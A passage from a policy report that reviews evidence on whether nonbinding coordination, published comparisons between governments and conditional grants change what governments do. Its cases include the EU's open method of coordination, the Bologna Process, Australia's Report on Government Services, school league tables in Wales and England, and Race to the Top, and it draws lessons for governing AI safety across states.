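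López-Santana's evidence concerns the discussions before formal adoption. She found no convergence in policy, because each country fitted the shared ideas into its own institutions. Her interviews also cannot isolate the effect of the strategy. Spanish officials had already encountered many of the same ideas through EU grants in the 1980s and 1990s, so some of the apparent persuasion may have begun with that funding.

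Vanhercke traced the EU's ideas as far as legislation, interviewing more than 30 decision makers in Belgium and at EU level about pensions. He chose Belgium because he expected the method to work there. The country reformed its pensions gradually, people were generally favourable to the EU, and Belgian ministers had helped design the EU's coordination of pensions in 2001.

His interviewees said that European comparisons helped persuade trade unions that early retirement was a "Belgian problem" and no longer a "Belgian model". Union and employer negotiators said that European statistics and arguments played a key role in a later agreement that raised the age for early retirement benefits. In 2006 the government increased the minimum income for older people, and a former pensions minister recalled justifying the increase on the grounds that the benefit had been below the EU's poverty line.

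The politicians also used European pressure for their own purposes. In 2003, the pensions minister told staff to leave in some of the Commission's criticism of early retirement because it would be useful later. Vanhercke therefore calls the method a "selective amplifier", which domestic politicians use to strengthen the messages they like. He thinks this use mattered more than peer review or naming and shaming.

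Most of these changes are formal adoption, and the evidence that the method caused them comes from participants' memories. The OECD and the EU, in its economic guidelines, had already warned Belgium about the cost of its pensions, so reform might have happened anyway. Vanhercke also picked a favourable case, so his results provide little evidence of how often the method works elsewhere. A British official told him that the pensions process had been a bureaucratic exercise of no particular value to the UK.

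Selective amplification is also unlikely to produce convergence. If Belgian ministers use European comparisons to limit early retirement while ministers in another country use them to defend higher benefits, the method has influenced both countries without making their policies more alike.

### The Commission's own evaluation

In 2007 the Commission ordered an outside evaluation of how the EU coordinated national policies on growth and jobs. According to Toulemonde, one of the evaluators, the team carried out 16 case studies in 13 countries. The studies covered ageing, regulation, lifelong learning and the rules for professions such as law, each in four countries. The team chose countries known for either good or bad results and also interviewed 70 people in 18 countries.

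The evaluators used contribution analysis. They set out the steps by which a guideline was supposed to lead to a reform, then used documents and interviews to check each step and look for other causes. They did not estimate what would have happened without the guidelines because they considered such an estimate impossible.

The evaluators concluded that the process had a small effect on the reform agenda in most countries, mainly because officials learned from one another and began to think in the guidelines' terms. Peer pressure was weaker than the evaluators had first assumed. They judged the process a success under a standard agreed with the evaluation's steering group, which required only a marginal influence in about half of the countries. If the standard had been consistent practice, the same results would have fallen far short.

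The individual cases show how a guideline can fail to change practice. The EU wanted 12.5% of working-age adults to be in education or training. Greece passed a law in 2005 with the same target for 2010, but by the time of the evaluation it had taken no significant action. Slovenia prepared a pension reform after a recommendation in 2006, then delayed it and cut it back, partly because a strong pensioners' lobby belonged to the governing coalition. Portugal did reform its pensions, but the evaluators attributed this mainly to a new government, public alarm about the system's finances and the EU's limits on budget deficits.

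Portugal's case also points to a wider difficulty in isolating the guidelines' effect. The evaluators estimated that about half of the reforms in the guidelines relied on soft coordination alone. For the rest, the EU could also use spending programmes or binding rules. A study that attributes every reform to the guidelines will therefore credit them with the effects of spending and binding rules.

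### Why optimists and pessimists disagree

Researchers argued for years about whether the method worked. Büchs (2009), in *The Open Method of Coordination – Effectively preventing welfare state retrenchment?*, thinks they were often answering different questions. Optimists asked whether and how the EU could influence national policy without binding rules, while pessimists asked whether the method was strong enough to protect welfare states from cuts, given single-market competition and limits on government borrowing.

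When Germany cut benefits for the long-term unemployed, its government justified the change by citing the European Employment Strategy and similar reforms in other countries. This reform can support both the optimists' view that European ideas matter and the pessimists' view that the method fails to protect the welfare state. Büchs suggests the method may even have made the cuts easier by providing respectable arguments for them.

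To answer the pessimists' question, Büchs looked at outcomes such as social spending, poverty and inequality in the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. She concluded that the method had largely failed to prevent welfare cuts. She cautioned that these data cannot prove a link in either direction, since outcomes also depend on economic growth, ageing and many other factors.

Neither camp focused on whether countries became more alike. Germany's cuts might have brought its benefits closer to those of less generous countries, a kind of convergence the optimists didn't want.

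### Why the record is mixed

Borrás and Radaelli examined 52 journal articles on the method that other researchers had cited at least once. Twenty-five reported that it spread information or learning, while 14 dismissed it as cheap talk. Only eight reported convergence. Another 15 reported none of the effects that the review was looking for. (The totals add up to more than 52 because some articles reported several effects.)

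Much of this research was also thin. Twenty-nine of the articles contained no original data, 43 were descriptive or narrative, and only one relied on explicitly quantitative methods, so the eight reports of convergence cannot all be based on measurements of a shrinking gap between countries. Borrás and Radaelli warn that the sample is biased and add evidence from books and other reports, but they still conclude that the results are mixed overall.

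Their main explanation is that the EU used one method to promote both experimentation and convergence, which need different tools. To experiment, governments need freedom to try different policies and discuss their failures, but the EU gave them targets and monitored them from above. The reviews often turned into negotiations, in which officials have little reason to admit mistakes. Convergence requires some way to deal with governments that don't keep their commitments, and the method never had an effective one.

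European governments rejected naming and shaming as a general way of monitoring reform. When the European Commission tried to make research funding depend on accepting a charter for researchers and a code on recruitment, governments objected so strongly that the Commission softened the condition. Peer review run by the governments under review is likely to be lenient, since each reviewer will later be reviewed by the others.

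Domestic politics also affected reform. Borrás and Radaelli cite research on Italy and Poland in which labour market reforms started and stopped as power shifted between governments more and less friendly to the EU. A study of social policy in France and Germany found that few people involved in national policy had heard of the plans their governments sent to the EU, and that the main reforms in those plans were already under way. This is some of the clearest evidence that the plans described changes that would have happened anyway.

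A shortage of staff made things worse, because governments needed people to write the reports, attend the meetings and get several ministries to cooperate. Borrás and Radaelli found that reporting to the EU had become better coordinated but saw no sign that this carried over to policymaking in general.

Borrás and Radaelli recommend choosing tools based on how well governments understand the solution and how much they would gain from coordinating. For learning, they suggest regular exchanges on specific themes and databases of national policies. For convergence, they suggest tighter reporting, independent evaluation of national reports and stronger pressure on governments that fall behind. In AI safety, uncertainty about which rules work best favours experiments, but the harm a lax government can cause its neighbours favours convergence. A framework that tries to promote both learning and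 convergence with a single set of reports could repeat the EU's mistake.

### The Bologna Process

The evidence of convergence is stronger in higher education. In 1999, ministers from 29 European countries signed the Bologna Declaration, a nonbinding agreement to make their university systems more compatible. The Bologna Process that followed is separate from the EU's open method, but it also relies on common goals, regular reports and comparisons between countries.

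Voegtle, Knill and Dobbins (2011), in *To what extent does transnational communication drive cross-national policy convergence?*, studied its effect on degree structures and on quality assurance, meaning the way a country checks the standard of its universities. Unlike the studies of employment and pensions, theirs compared participating countries with countries that did not take part. If the participants had converged only because of some wider trend, such as growing competition for students, the other countries should have converged about as much.

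Higher education policies generally converged more among countries in the Bologna Process than among those outside it, although the amount varied between policies. Countries outside the process also moved towards the participants' policies, but less. Voegtle and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Bologna's ideas spread beyond its members. If so, the difference between the two groups understates the effect of the process, because the process influenced both.

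Vögtle continued this work in her 2014 book, *Higher education policy convergence and the Bologna process*, which compared pairs of countries among 20 OECD members between 1996 and 2008. The period began before the Bologna declaration, so she could see whether policies were already becoming more similar. She concluded that the process had led to substantial harmonisation beyond the general trend.

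These two studies come closest to separating a nonbinding framework's effect from convergence that would have happened anyway. They don't settle the question, because countries chose whether to join, and those that did may already have wanted to change. Both studies also measure formal adoption, so they don't show whether universities teach and examine students in similar ways.

Bologna also had an easier task than the employment strategy. A country benefits when its degrees match its neighbours', because its graduates can study and work abroad more easily, much as two states benefit from using the same incident reporting form. Quality assurance is harder to align, since a country might prefer to be lenient with its own universities. Bologna therefore supports the prediction that governments will converge on forms and definitions, but it is much weaker evidence that they will converge on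 inspections and penalties.

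## Does publishing comparisons between governments change what they do?

Publishing comparisons can change behaviour when the people compared have something to lose. The best evidence comes from British schools and hospitals. Australia and Germany have compared whole governments. These comparisons improved the governments' data and sometimes led a government to look into poor results, but there is little evidence that they narrowed the gaps between governments.

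### How benchmarking should work

Governments borrowed benchmarking from business, where it takes two forms, according to Fenna. A company may compare itself with leading firms to copy their methods, and only its own managers see the results. Or a head office may compare its branches and give less money to the weak ones. In a federation, the equivalents are states that compare themselves with one another as equals and a central government that rates them.

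Both forms are harder for governments. A firm can judge success by its profits, and if it doesn't improve it may go out of business. A government faces no such threat, so benchmarking has to supply the pressure. In theory, voters who see a neighbouring state get better results will hold their own government to the same standard, which economists call yardstick competition. Fenna quotes the researcher Åge Johnsen, who thinks an opposition party gains little by pointing out that a government came first but a lot by exposing one that came last. If he is right, comparisons should push governments to avoid last place more than to aim for first.

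In the enforcement game described earlier, publication works like a fine. A state gains 1 by being lax but loses R if anyone notices, which happens with probability v. It therefore does better by being strict when v × R is more than 1. A comparison that hardly anyone reads won't make the state strict, even if exposure would be very embarrassing.

The pressure also depends on the quality of the comparison. Governments have to agree on indicators, and they can agree more easily on outputs, such as the number of inspections, than on outcomes, such as the harm prevented. They then all have to collect the data in the same way every year.

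Someone also has to publish the results, even when they embarrass a government. Private organisations can do this freely, and the Pew Center in the United States and the Bertelsmann Foundation in Germany have graded states. But they cannot make a government hand over data, and Fenna warns that they may end up measuring whatever they can get data on.

Rewards and penalties make comparisons matter more, but they also create problems. In 2000 the Swiss federal government began signing performance contracts with the cantons that ran its employment offices, promising extra money to the best performers. It dropped the rewards almost immediately. The indicators didn't count a canton's success in preventing unemployment or show a weak office how to improve, and the offices that missed out on the extra money were often the ones that needed it.

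Another Swiss scheme compares cantons on sustainable development without penalising anyone, and it has gained participants. Felix Knüpling, who edited a book of such cases with Fenna, concludes that governments are most willing to join schemes without targets or public shaming. He adds that nobody yet knows whether those schemes improve performance.

### Australia's yearly report

The leading example of a cooperative scheme is Australia's, which its heads of government set up in 1993. The first *Report on Government Services* appeared two years later. By 2011 it covered schools, hospitals, police, prisons, public housing and other services, which together made up more than two-thirds of government recurrent spending. A committee of senior officials from every government runs the scheme, and the Productivity Commission, an independent federal research body, provides the chair and staff.

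In *Benchmarking and Australia's Report on Government Services*, Banks and McDonald, then the committee's chair and the head of its staff, say that several rules have kept the states involved. A state can withhold its own figures but cannot stop the others from publishing theirs. The committee prints what it has without waiting for everyone, and once a few states report, the rest soon follow. Each government gets a page in every chapter to explain its results. The report's wide range of services also helps, because a state that does badly on hospitals may do well on policing.

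The committee has avoided passing judgement. It doesn't systematically identify the best methods, and it has resisted summing up results in traffic-light colours because it wants readers to look at the details and caveats. It also doesn't adjust the figures for local conditions. The Northern Territory has high unit costs for nearly every service, largely because its population is small and scattered, and the committee leaves readers to allow for that.

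The report's clearest effect has been on measurement. Many agencies had to upgrade rudimentary information systems to supply the data. Officials also had to agree on what each service was for, and they argued, for example, over whether childcare should mainly help parents work or help children develop. The committee also played a key role in introducing national school tests. These changes fit the prediction that governments will adopt common definitions and reporting formats fairly readily.

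Its effect on the services themselves is harder to establish. Banks and McDonald call the evidence "circumstantial". The report showed that average hospital costs had improved when Victoria began funding hospitals according to the cases they treated, and other states later introduced similar methods. Victoria's electronic courts for minor traffic offences also spread after the report showed how efficient they were. But states might have copied both ideas without the report.

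More than a decade later, the report's staff still found it difficult to link their work to specific reforms. Their submission to a government review, the Productivity Commission's *Council on Federal Financial Relations review of the Report on Government Services* (2024), gives two recent cases in which the figures prompted action. Queensland's health minister ordered a clinical review after the 2024 edition showed a rise in deaths of babies around the time of birth. The Australian Capital Territory cited the 2023 edition when it announced a review of the high proportion of First Nations people in its justice system. Both governments looked for causes, as a comparison should lead them to do, but a review does not in itself change practice.

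The staff had also tried to go beyond comparing numbers with a research project called What Works, but they ended it because the method didn't always produce useful advice for policymakers. Officials may learn from a comparison that a neighbour gets better results without learning how it gets them.

The report also has a modest audience. Its web pages had about 36,000 views in the month after the 2023 release and averaged 14,800 a month afterward. But a review published by the Australian Treasury (2025) found that people trust the report and that governments use it to compare themselves with one another.

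Neither Banks and McDonald nor the Productivity Commission's staff measured whether the states' results became more alike. The report was mainly meant to improve results, and the gap between states will not narrow if those ahead improve as fast as those behind.

### The COAG Reform Council

The Council of Australian Governments (COAG), a forum of the prime minister and the state and territory leaders, also tried a more critical approach when it set up the COAG Reform Council in 2006 to monitor its agreements. The Reform Council's job grew in 2008, when the federal government merged more than 90 separate payments to the states into five broad grants. Each state could now decide how to spend its schools grant on schools, and in return the Reform Council would publish a yearly assessment of the state's results.

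The federal government could not withhold these grants from a state that did badly. O'Loughlin, who ran the Reform Council's staff, explains in *Benchmarking and accountability* that the state's reputation was the only incentive.

The Reform Council could easily publish comparisons of school test results. In 2008, 91% of Australian pupils in Year 5, who are about ten years old, met the national minimum standard in reading. The figure was at least 94% in New South Wales, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory, 87% in Queensland and 63% in the Northern Territory, where 41% of pupils were Indigenous.

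Queensland's test results that year embarrassed its government. Its premier commissioned an outside expert to review primary schools, and the Reform Council later noted that Queensland had improved more consistently than other states. This is the best Australian example of publicity leading to action and then to better results. But a state with an unusually bad year will often do better afterwards anyway. The example was also chosen by the Reform Council's own head of staff, and a single success doesn't show how often publicity works.

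Results for Indigenous pupils were less encouraging. The Reform Council compared their reading results in 2008 and 2011 for four year groups in each of the eight states and territories. Of these 32 comparisons, four showed a significant improvement, two a significant decline and 26 no significant change. All four improvements were in Queensland and Western Australia. Some states have few Indigenous pupils, so real changes there may not have been statistically significant. The figures compare each state only with its own earlier results, so they don't show whether the states' results converged or diverged.

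The Reform Council also had to certify that states had met targets before the federal government paid them a reward. States set many of these targets in their own plans, subject to federal approval, and some were much more ambitious than others. The Council had no mandate to judge how hard a target was. O'Loughlin points out that a state could meet every target and still achieve less than one that had missed harder ones. Downs and colleagues described the same problem with treaties, where easy terms produce good compliance. The Council wanted someone independent to assess how ambitious each state's targets were and publish the assessment.

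By late 2013 the Reform Council was criticising the leaders it reported to, finding that reform had slowed and that they had paid too little attention to who would carry it out, according to SBS's *COAG report says reform pace is slowing*. The Business Council of Australia was concerned that 15 of 32 main indicators showed little or no progress or had got worse (*Time for COAG to Sweat the Big Stuff*, 2013). The final health report was more positive. Life expectancy had risen, emergency waiting times were improving and fewer people smoked, according to Smith's *COAG report into Healthcare in Australia Delivers Positive and Negative News* (2014). These national trends have many causes, and they also don't show whether the gaps between states changed.

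The Reform Council closed on 30 June 2014, after Tony Abbott's new federal government abandoned the programme. The government said federal departments could do the work, according to The Mandarin's *Mary Ann O'Loughlin on federalism, demands of public service*. In The Mandarin's *'Undemocratic, opaque, ad hoc'*, a critic named Kildea called the closure a "real shame" and said it had made relations between governments less accountable. Federal departments are also less independent than the council was, because the federal government is a party to the agreements they assess.

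Something similar had happened in England, where a new national government announced in 2010 that it would abolish the Audit Commission, which had monitored the performance of local councils for two decades. Australia's yearly report, which draws no conclusions about any government, is still published. Three cases are too few to prove that milder comparisons last longer, but a body that publishes unwelcome results needs some protection from the governments that fund it.

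### Germany's permission to compare

In August 2009 Germany added Article 91d to its constitution. It allows, but doesn't require, the federal government and the Länder, Germany's states, to compare the performance of their administrations and publish the results. *Towards benchmarking in Germany*, by Konzendorf and Hathaway, two officials from the federal interior ministry, describes how politicians discussed setting up a joint benchmarking agency but settled for Article 91d.

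The article had a slow start. In November 2010 the interior ministers of the Länder approved a plan for comparative studies and asked each of their working groups to choose a topic. The plan set out aims and methods but didn't settle who would organise the work. The Länder sometimes reject federal proposals as interference in their affairs, which makes a compulsory scheme unlikely.

Voluntary comparisons had spread well before the amendment, mostly at the local level. One network had run more than 240 projects since 1996, involving over 2,600 municipalities and other institutions. In 1998 Saxony and Bavaria began comparing their tax offices, and five more of the 16 Länder later joined. Officials measured costs, completed work and the satisfaction of staff and taxpayers. They also studied how the offices worked to find out why their results differed, which the Australian report does not do.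 Those involved reported significant improvements, though they were judging their own project.

International school tests provoked a broader response. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds every three years, led to a German supplement, PISA-E. This compared the Länder and examined how far their results reflected differences in school systems, parents' education and home conditions. In 2009 new studies replaced it, which test whether pupils in each of the Länder meet standards their education ministers set jointly.

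The Länder guard their control of schools but have accepted common standards and regular comparisons. The original test may have been harder to dismiss as federal interference because it came from an international organisation. As in Australia, though, only the measurement demonstrably became more uniform. Konzendorf and Hathaway give no figures on whether weaker Länder caught up or teaching became more similar.

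### What happened when Wales stopped publishing school results

The United Kingdom provides a better test than Australia or Germany, whose cases can't show what governments would have done without the comparisons. Wales stopped publishing tables of school exam results after devolution gave it control of its schools, while England kept publishing them.

Burgess, Wilson and Worth, in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, compared the two countries before and after the change. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

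effect = change in Wales − change in England.

If results had risen by 3 points in England and by 1 in Wales, the estimated effect of dropping the tables would be −2 points. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the countries and anything that affected both equally. The estimate is valid only if Welsh results would otherwise have followed the English trend, so another Welsh reform at the same time could distort it.

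Burgess and colleagues found that Welsh schools became markedly less effective relative to English ones after Wales abolished school league tables. Pupils lost about two grades each at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, according to Teaching Times' *Impact Of School Performance Information On Pupil Progress*. This is equivalent to dropping one grade in each of two subjects. The loss was three grades in the worst-performing quarter of schools, and the effect was greatest in schools with the most pupils from poor families, according to Tes' *Abolishing league tables impacts results*. Schools in the top quarter showed no effect.

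These results suggest that publication had been narrowing the gap between schools. Without the tables, the gap between the top and bottom quarters in Wales grew by roughly three grades compared with England. This fits Johnsen's view that people work harder to avoid last place than to reach first, but conflicts with the prediction that uniform incentives leave weaker organisations further behind. The weakest schools evidently had some capacity to improve that they didn't use without the pressure of published tables.

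The difference was measured in exam results, which the tables also reported. English schools may have coached pupils harder for the exams that counted, so part of the difference may reflect better test preparation rather than more learning.

The research itself became a comparison that embarrassed the Welsh government. Wales reversed its policy in 2011, and the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* says press coverage of the findings contributed to the decision. The university employed the researchers, so it has an interest in claiming that their work influenced policy.

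### Hospital waits and gaming

England also punished hospitals that kept patients waiting too long, while the other UK nations did not. In 2013, Bevan and Wilson examined this experiment and the Welsh one. Public rankings improved the performance of both schools and hospitals, according to *The success of 'naming and shaming'*, the University of Bristol's summary of their work. Because hospitals faced penalties as well as publicity, their improvement doesn't show what publicity would have achieved alone.

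Hospitals also met the targets by making some patients wait longer. The summary describes "tail gunning", in which a hospital concentrated each year on the patients whose long waits might make it miss that year's target or the next. Suppose a hospital can perform 100 operations a month. If it moves ten long-waiting patients to the front of the queue, ten others wait longer. The longest wait falls and the hospital meets its target without treating more people. This may be fair to the ten who had waited longest, but it is harmful if some of the others needed surgery more urgently.

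People may neglect whatever an indicator leaves out, as when teachers teach to the test, or arrange their work to score well without any real improvement, which Fenna calls gaming. Defenders of targets reply that better design can limit the damage and that the overall gain may still be worth it. An AI framework that ranked states by the number of risk assessments they completed would encourage both problems, since an agency could split one assessment into five or fill in the form without examining the system.

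A larger difficulty in applying this evidence to federations is that the British experiments ranked schools and hospitals, not governments. Parents who see bad results can choose another school, and a minister can replace a hospital's managers. Few people would move to another state because its AI inspectors are more thorough, and no national minister can dismiss a state premier. The state's voters can, but they would have to notice the comparison and care about it more than taxes, schools and the other election issues.

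### Cybersecurity scores that governments give themselves

The closest technical precedent for comparing AI safety practice is the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review in the United States. Each year state, local, tribal and territorial governments assess their own security programmes against a framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. They score themselves from 1 to 7, and the recommended level is 5, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025). Officials can then compare their results with those of similar organisations and with their own earlier scores.

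Participation has grown greatly. The early figures below come from the 2017 and 2018 editions of the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR)*.

| Review | Participating organisations | Local governments | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 476 | 129 | 27% |
| 2018 | 669 | 277 | 41% |
| 2024 | 4,151 | 3,538 | 85% |

This growth in local participation is impressive for a voluntary scheme, especially since many local governments are small, but it makes the average score a poor guide to progress. Suppose local governments scored 3 and all other participants scored 5 in both 2017 and 2024. The overall average would still fall from 4.5 to 3.3, because local governments made up a larger share of participants in 2024. To find out whether governments are improving, or whether localities are catching up with states, analysts need to follow the same organisations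 over time and report the two groups separately.

Even then, the scores depend on who fills in the form. Two cities with identical defences may rate themselves differently because one applies stricter standards. A town that hires its first security specialist may discover problems it had missed and lower its own score. Governments with the least expertise are also the least able to assess themselves, so errors are probably largest where accurate information would be most useful. Outsiders could check a sample of the answers, as auditors now do for some agencies' use of AI.

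Self-scoring does have one advantage when a low score carries no penalty, because governments have less reason to exaggerate and the review is more useful for learning. If a central government started using the scores to rank states or distribute money, states would have a reason to inflate their answers, and the central government would have no independent data to check them against.

Many of these governments remain exposed to cyberattacks after more than a decade of reviews. *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes them as particularly vulnerable and cites an attack on Oakland, California, that compromised 600 gigabytes of city employees' data. Attackers have also become more capable, so security might have been worse without the review.

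The review's support network lost its federal money in 2025 and entered 2026 dependent on members' fees. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which had worked with the Department of Homeland Security to help governments act on their results, began charging for membership in June 2025. Federal support for state and local cybersecurity programmes ended that year, according to the Center for Internet Security's *2025 Year in Review*. The Center spent more than $1 million a month to maintain services for over 19,000 organisations until it had arranged for members to fund them. If poorer governments leave the network and also stop taking part in the review, the average score could rise without any government becoming more secure.

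## Do conditional grants produce the same practice or only the same laws?

Conditional grants are good at getting governments to pass similar laws but have changed practice less reliably. The clearest success came from a scheme that paid only after an independent body had checked the work. The most detailed evidence comes from Race to the Top, a competition for school funding that the US government launched in 2009.

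A central government can attach conditions to grants in several ways. It can add them to a formula grant, which gives every state an amount based on a measure such as population, and withhold some of the money from states that don't comply. It can hold a competition and fund only the best plans. Or it can pay a state only after checking that it has finished a reform.

These designs distribute risk differently. A state that refuses the conditions on a formula grant loses part of the grant and has to cut something it already pays for. A competition can produce reforms even in states that win no money, because they have to act before the winners are known. Payment on completion protects the funder from broken promises, but a poor state has to find the money for inspectors and equipment first.

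### The drinking age and the limits on federal pressure

In 1984 Congress voted to withhold part of a state's federal highway money if the state let people under 21 buy alcohol. The penalty was 5% at first and 10% later. By mid-1988 every state had set its minimum age at 21.

South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, challenged the law and lost. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may attach conditions to grants if they serve the general welfare, are clear, relate to the purpose of the money and don't require a state to do anything unconstitutional. Congress also may not apply so much pressure that the state has no real choice, but the Court thought losing 5% of highway money was far less pressure than that.

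In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled for the first time that a condition Congress had placed on federal grants was unconstitutionally coercive. The 2010 health reform required states to expand Medicaid or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money. Chief Justice Roberts calculated that this could cost a state more than 10% of its budget, whereas South Dakota had risked less than half of 1% in the earlier drinking-age case. The ruling allowed the many states that refused the expansion to keep their existing Medicaid funding.

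Congress can thus offer new money on fairly demanding terms and threaten to withhold a modest share of existing money. The Supreme Court has not said at what point between half of 1% and 10% of a state's budget such a threat becomes unconstitutional. The same question applies to attempts to use broadband money against state AI laws.

The drinking-age condition produced nearly uniform law, but the federal government checked only the statutes. States wrote different exceptions, such as for drinking at home with a parent, and police seldom enforced the rules. The public health researchers Alexander Wagenaar and Mark Wolfson estimated in the 1990s that about two in every 1,000 occasions of underage drinking led to an arrest. Penalties for the bars and shops that sold the alcohol were even rarer.

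The laws seem to have saved lives anyway. Studies comparing states before and after they raised the drinking age have mostly found fewer crash deaths among young people. A bar that could lose its licence may ask for identification even if inspectors rarely visit. A weakly enforced law can therefore still have an effect, particularly when the rule is simple and violations are easy to recognise.

### How Race to the Top worked

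The economic stimulus law of 2009 set aside $4.35 billion for Race to the Top. Congress named a few broad priorities and let the Department of Education choose which policies to reward, according to *Results of President Obama's Race to the Top* (Howell 2015). In the first two rounds, outside reviewers scored each state's application out of 500 points.

| What reviewers scored | Points |
|---|---|
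| Teachers and principals | 138 |
| The state's reform agenda, capacity and record | 125 |
| Standards and tests | 70 |
| General conditions, including school funding and charter schools | 55 |
| The lowest-achieving schools | 50 |
| Data systems | 47 |
| Science, technology, engineering and maths | 15 |

States earned points for what they had already done and for what they promised to do. Adopting common academic standards was worth up to 40 points, and the capacity to carry out and sustain the whole plan was worth 30. A state that legally barred schools from using pupils' results to evaluate teachers couldn't win unless it removed the barrier before applying.

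The competition ran during a severe recession, when states badly needed money. Forty states and the District of Columbia entered the first round, and Tennessee and Delaware won. Tennessee received about $500 million, equal to 10% of its annual school spending, and Delaware received about $120 million, equal to 5.7%. Over the four years of the grant, Tennessee's award averaged about 2.5% of school spending a year. The second round had ten winners. The third had seven, which received only $17 million to $43 million each.

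The department did monitor the winners. A state could draw 12.5% of its award immediately, but had to submit detailed local plans before it could get the rest. After that, payments depended on the state meeting its own goals and deadlines. It also had to submit annual reports and accept site visits.

### Reforms in states that won nothing

Every state could choose whether to enter the Race to the Top competition, so a proper experiment was impossible. Howell and Magazinnik (2017), in *Presidential Prescriptions for State Policy*, combined four sources: a survey of state legislators, governors' annual speeches, the states' applications and an inventory of the policies states had adopted. They concluded that the competition had increased adoption of the policies it promoted, both directly and indirectly.

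Howell's 2015 article gives the main figures from this research. His team recorded whether each state had enacted each policy in each year from 2001 to 2014, and ignored mere proposals. For comparison, it also tracked three similar policies that the competition did not reward, such as tougher requirements for finishing high school. (The District of Columbia counts as a state here.)

| Group | States | Promoted policies adopted by 2014 |
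|---|---|---|
| Won a grant | 19 | 88% |
| Applied but never won | 28 | 68% |
| Never applied | 4 | 56% |

Between 2001 and 2008, states enacted only about 10% of the policies, and the three groups were almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, even the states that never applied enacted more than half of the policies.

The competition could change state laws before any money arrived. Illinois passed a law on evaluating teachers and principals before its first application, lost, and adopted several more reforms before winning in the third round. California also changed its laws, won nothing and kept the changes. Alaska refused to apply because of concerns about federal power. In 2012, however, it decided that test data should count for 20% of a teacher's evaluation, rising to 50% later, and its governor said he didn't want the state to "bring up the rear". Alaska had no grant, but it seems to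 have acted partly because of how it compared with other states.

After adjusting for earlier policies and other differences between states, Howell found that winners were 37 percentage points more likely than states that never applied to have enacted a given policy. The estimate for losing applicants was about half as large. Winners were also more likely to adopt policies the competition did not reward, but that gap was less than half as large as the one for rewarded policies. If the unrewarded policies reflect a state's general willingness to reform, a little over half of the winners' lead could be due to the competition. This calculation is rough because it relies on three policies and a comparison group of four states.

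The states' promises are harder to interpret. Winning states were about 21 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy if they had promised it in their application. The difference was 31 points among losing states, which had no grant to protect. Many promises probably described what a state already intended to do.

People involved in the reforms disagreed about the competition's influence. About a third of state legislators told Howell's team that it had a "massive" or "big" impact on education policy in their state, while 49% called the impact minor and 19% saw none. State officials were more sceptical. In *Race to the Top* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, officials from six of 20 states said they had undertaken reforms to compete, while those from the other 14 said their reforms came from earlier or ongoing efforts. Officials may not like to admit that they changed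 a law for money, but their states may have wanted the reforms anyway.

The competition spread the promoted policies widely but did not make the three groups more alike. The average gap between the winners and the states that never applied grew from almost nothing to 32 points. A competition gives the most to the governments that are most willing and best prepared, so it is a poor way to help governments that are behind catch up.

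It also favoured states that could afford to act. In a follow-up, *Financial Incentives in Vertical Diffusion* (2021), Howell and Magazinnik found that states whose education budgets had survived the recession largely intact adopted more of the reforms, especially those with high up-front costs. In one estimate, a state whose school revenue per pupil had grown by 10% between 2007 and 2009 was about 8 percentage points more likely to have a promoted policy in place than one whose revenue had stayed flat. The recession made poor states want the money, but it also made them less able to pay for the rest of the reform. The finding about costly reforms is less secure because it weakens considerably under some other measures of revenue, but it fits the prediction that a uniform incentive will produce more reform where governments are stronger.

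### What the federal evaluation found

Howell's figures concern formal adoption. *Race to the Top* (Dragoset, Thomas and colleagues, 2016), a separate evaluation commissioned by the Department of Education, asked officials in every state which of the promoted policies and practices their states used. In spring 2013, the 12 early winners reported using significantly more of them than the states without grants did in four of six areas.

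| Area | Early winners | States without grants |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and tests | 72% | 46% |
| Low-performing schools | 65% | 53% |
| Charter schools | 61% | 41% |
| Certifying and evaluating teachers and principals | 37% | 20% |

In most areas the gap was one to three practices. It was about seven for teachers and principals, but the early winners were already ahead in that area in the 2007–08 school year. The evaluators found no significant difference in change over time between states with and without grants in any area. They concluded that the competition's influence on policy and practice was unclear.

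This seems to contradict Howell, but the two studies used different comparisons. The evaluation's group without grants included both the 28 losing applicants and the four states that never applied. If losing states also reformed to compete, as California did, their progress would hide part of the programme's effect. The evaluation also counted many detailed practices, which were presumably harder to change than a headline law.

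Neither study observed schools directly. The evaluators relied on what state officials told them, and for 2007–08 officials were recalling events from about four years earlier. Trends in national test scores were compatible with a positive effect on pupils, a negative effect or none.

### Similar laws, very different ratings

Teacher evaluation shows practice more closely, because states publish teachers' ratings. In 2009 only 15 states linked evaluations to pupils' test scores, according to Education Week's *Most States Link Evaluations to Student Test Scores* (2015). *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 states and the District of Columbia carried out major reforms of their evaluation systems between 2009 and 2017. Race to the Top was one reason. Another was that the federal government required similar reforms from states that wanted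 exemptions from No Child Left Behind, an older law that required every pupil to be proficient by 2014.

Daily practice did change. Evaluation had been infrequent and mostly a formality, but districts began to observe teachers regularly and give them feedback. Bleiberg and colleagues cite 2019 data on the rules in large school districts:

| Feature of the evaluation system | Large districts |
|---|---|
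| Teachers receive feedback | 91% |
| Teachers without tenure are evaluated every year | 86% |
| Pupils' achievement counts towards the rating | 75% |
| Ratings are a criterion for dismissal | 61% |
| Strong ratings can earn a bonus | 42% |

Features that make evaluation more routine are more common than those that cost money or threaten somebody's job. This fits the two games, which predict that governments will agree on procedures more readily than on penalties.

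Teacher ratings varied widely between states. *Revisiting The Widget Effect* (Kraft and Gilmour, 2017) collected ratings from 24 states that had adopted major reforms. In the vast majority, evaluators still gave fewer than 1% of teachers the lowest rating. But the share rated below "proficient" ranged from 0.7% in one state to 28.7% in another, and the share rated above it ranged from 6% to 62%. Teaching quality can hardly differ that much between states, so evaluators must have applied very different standards. Before the reforms, nearly all teachers everywhere had received a satisfactory rating. In this respect, states that passed similar laws became less alike, partly because the new scales had more categories.

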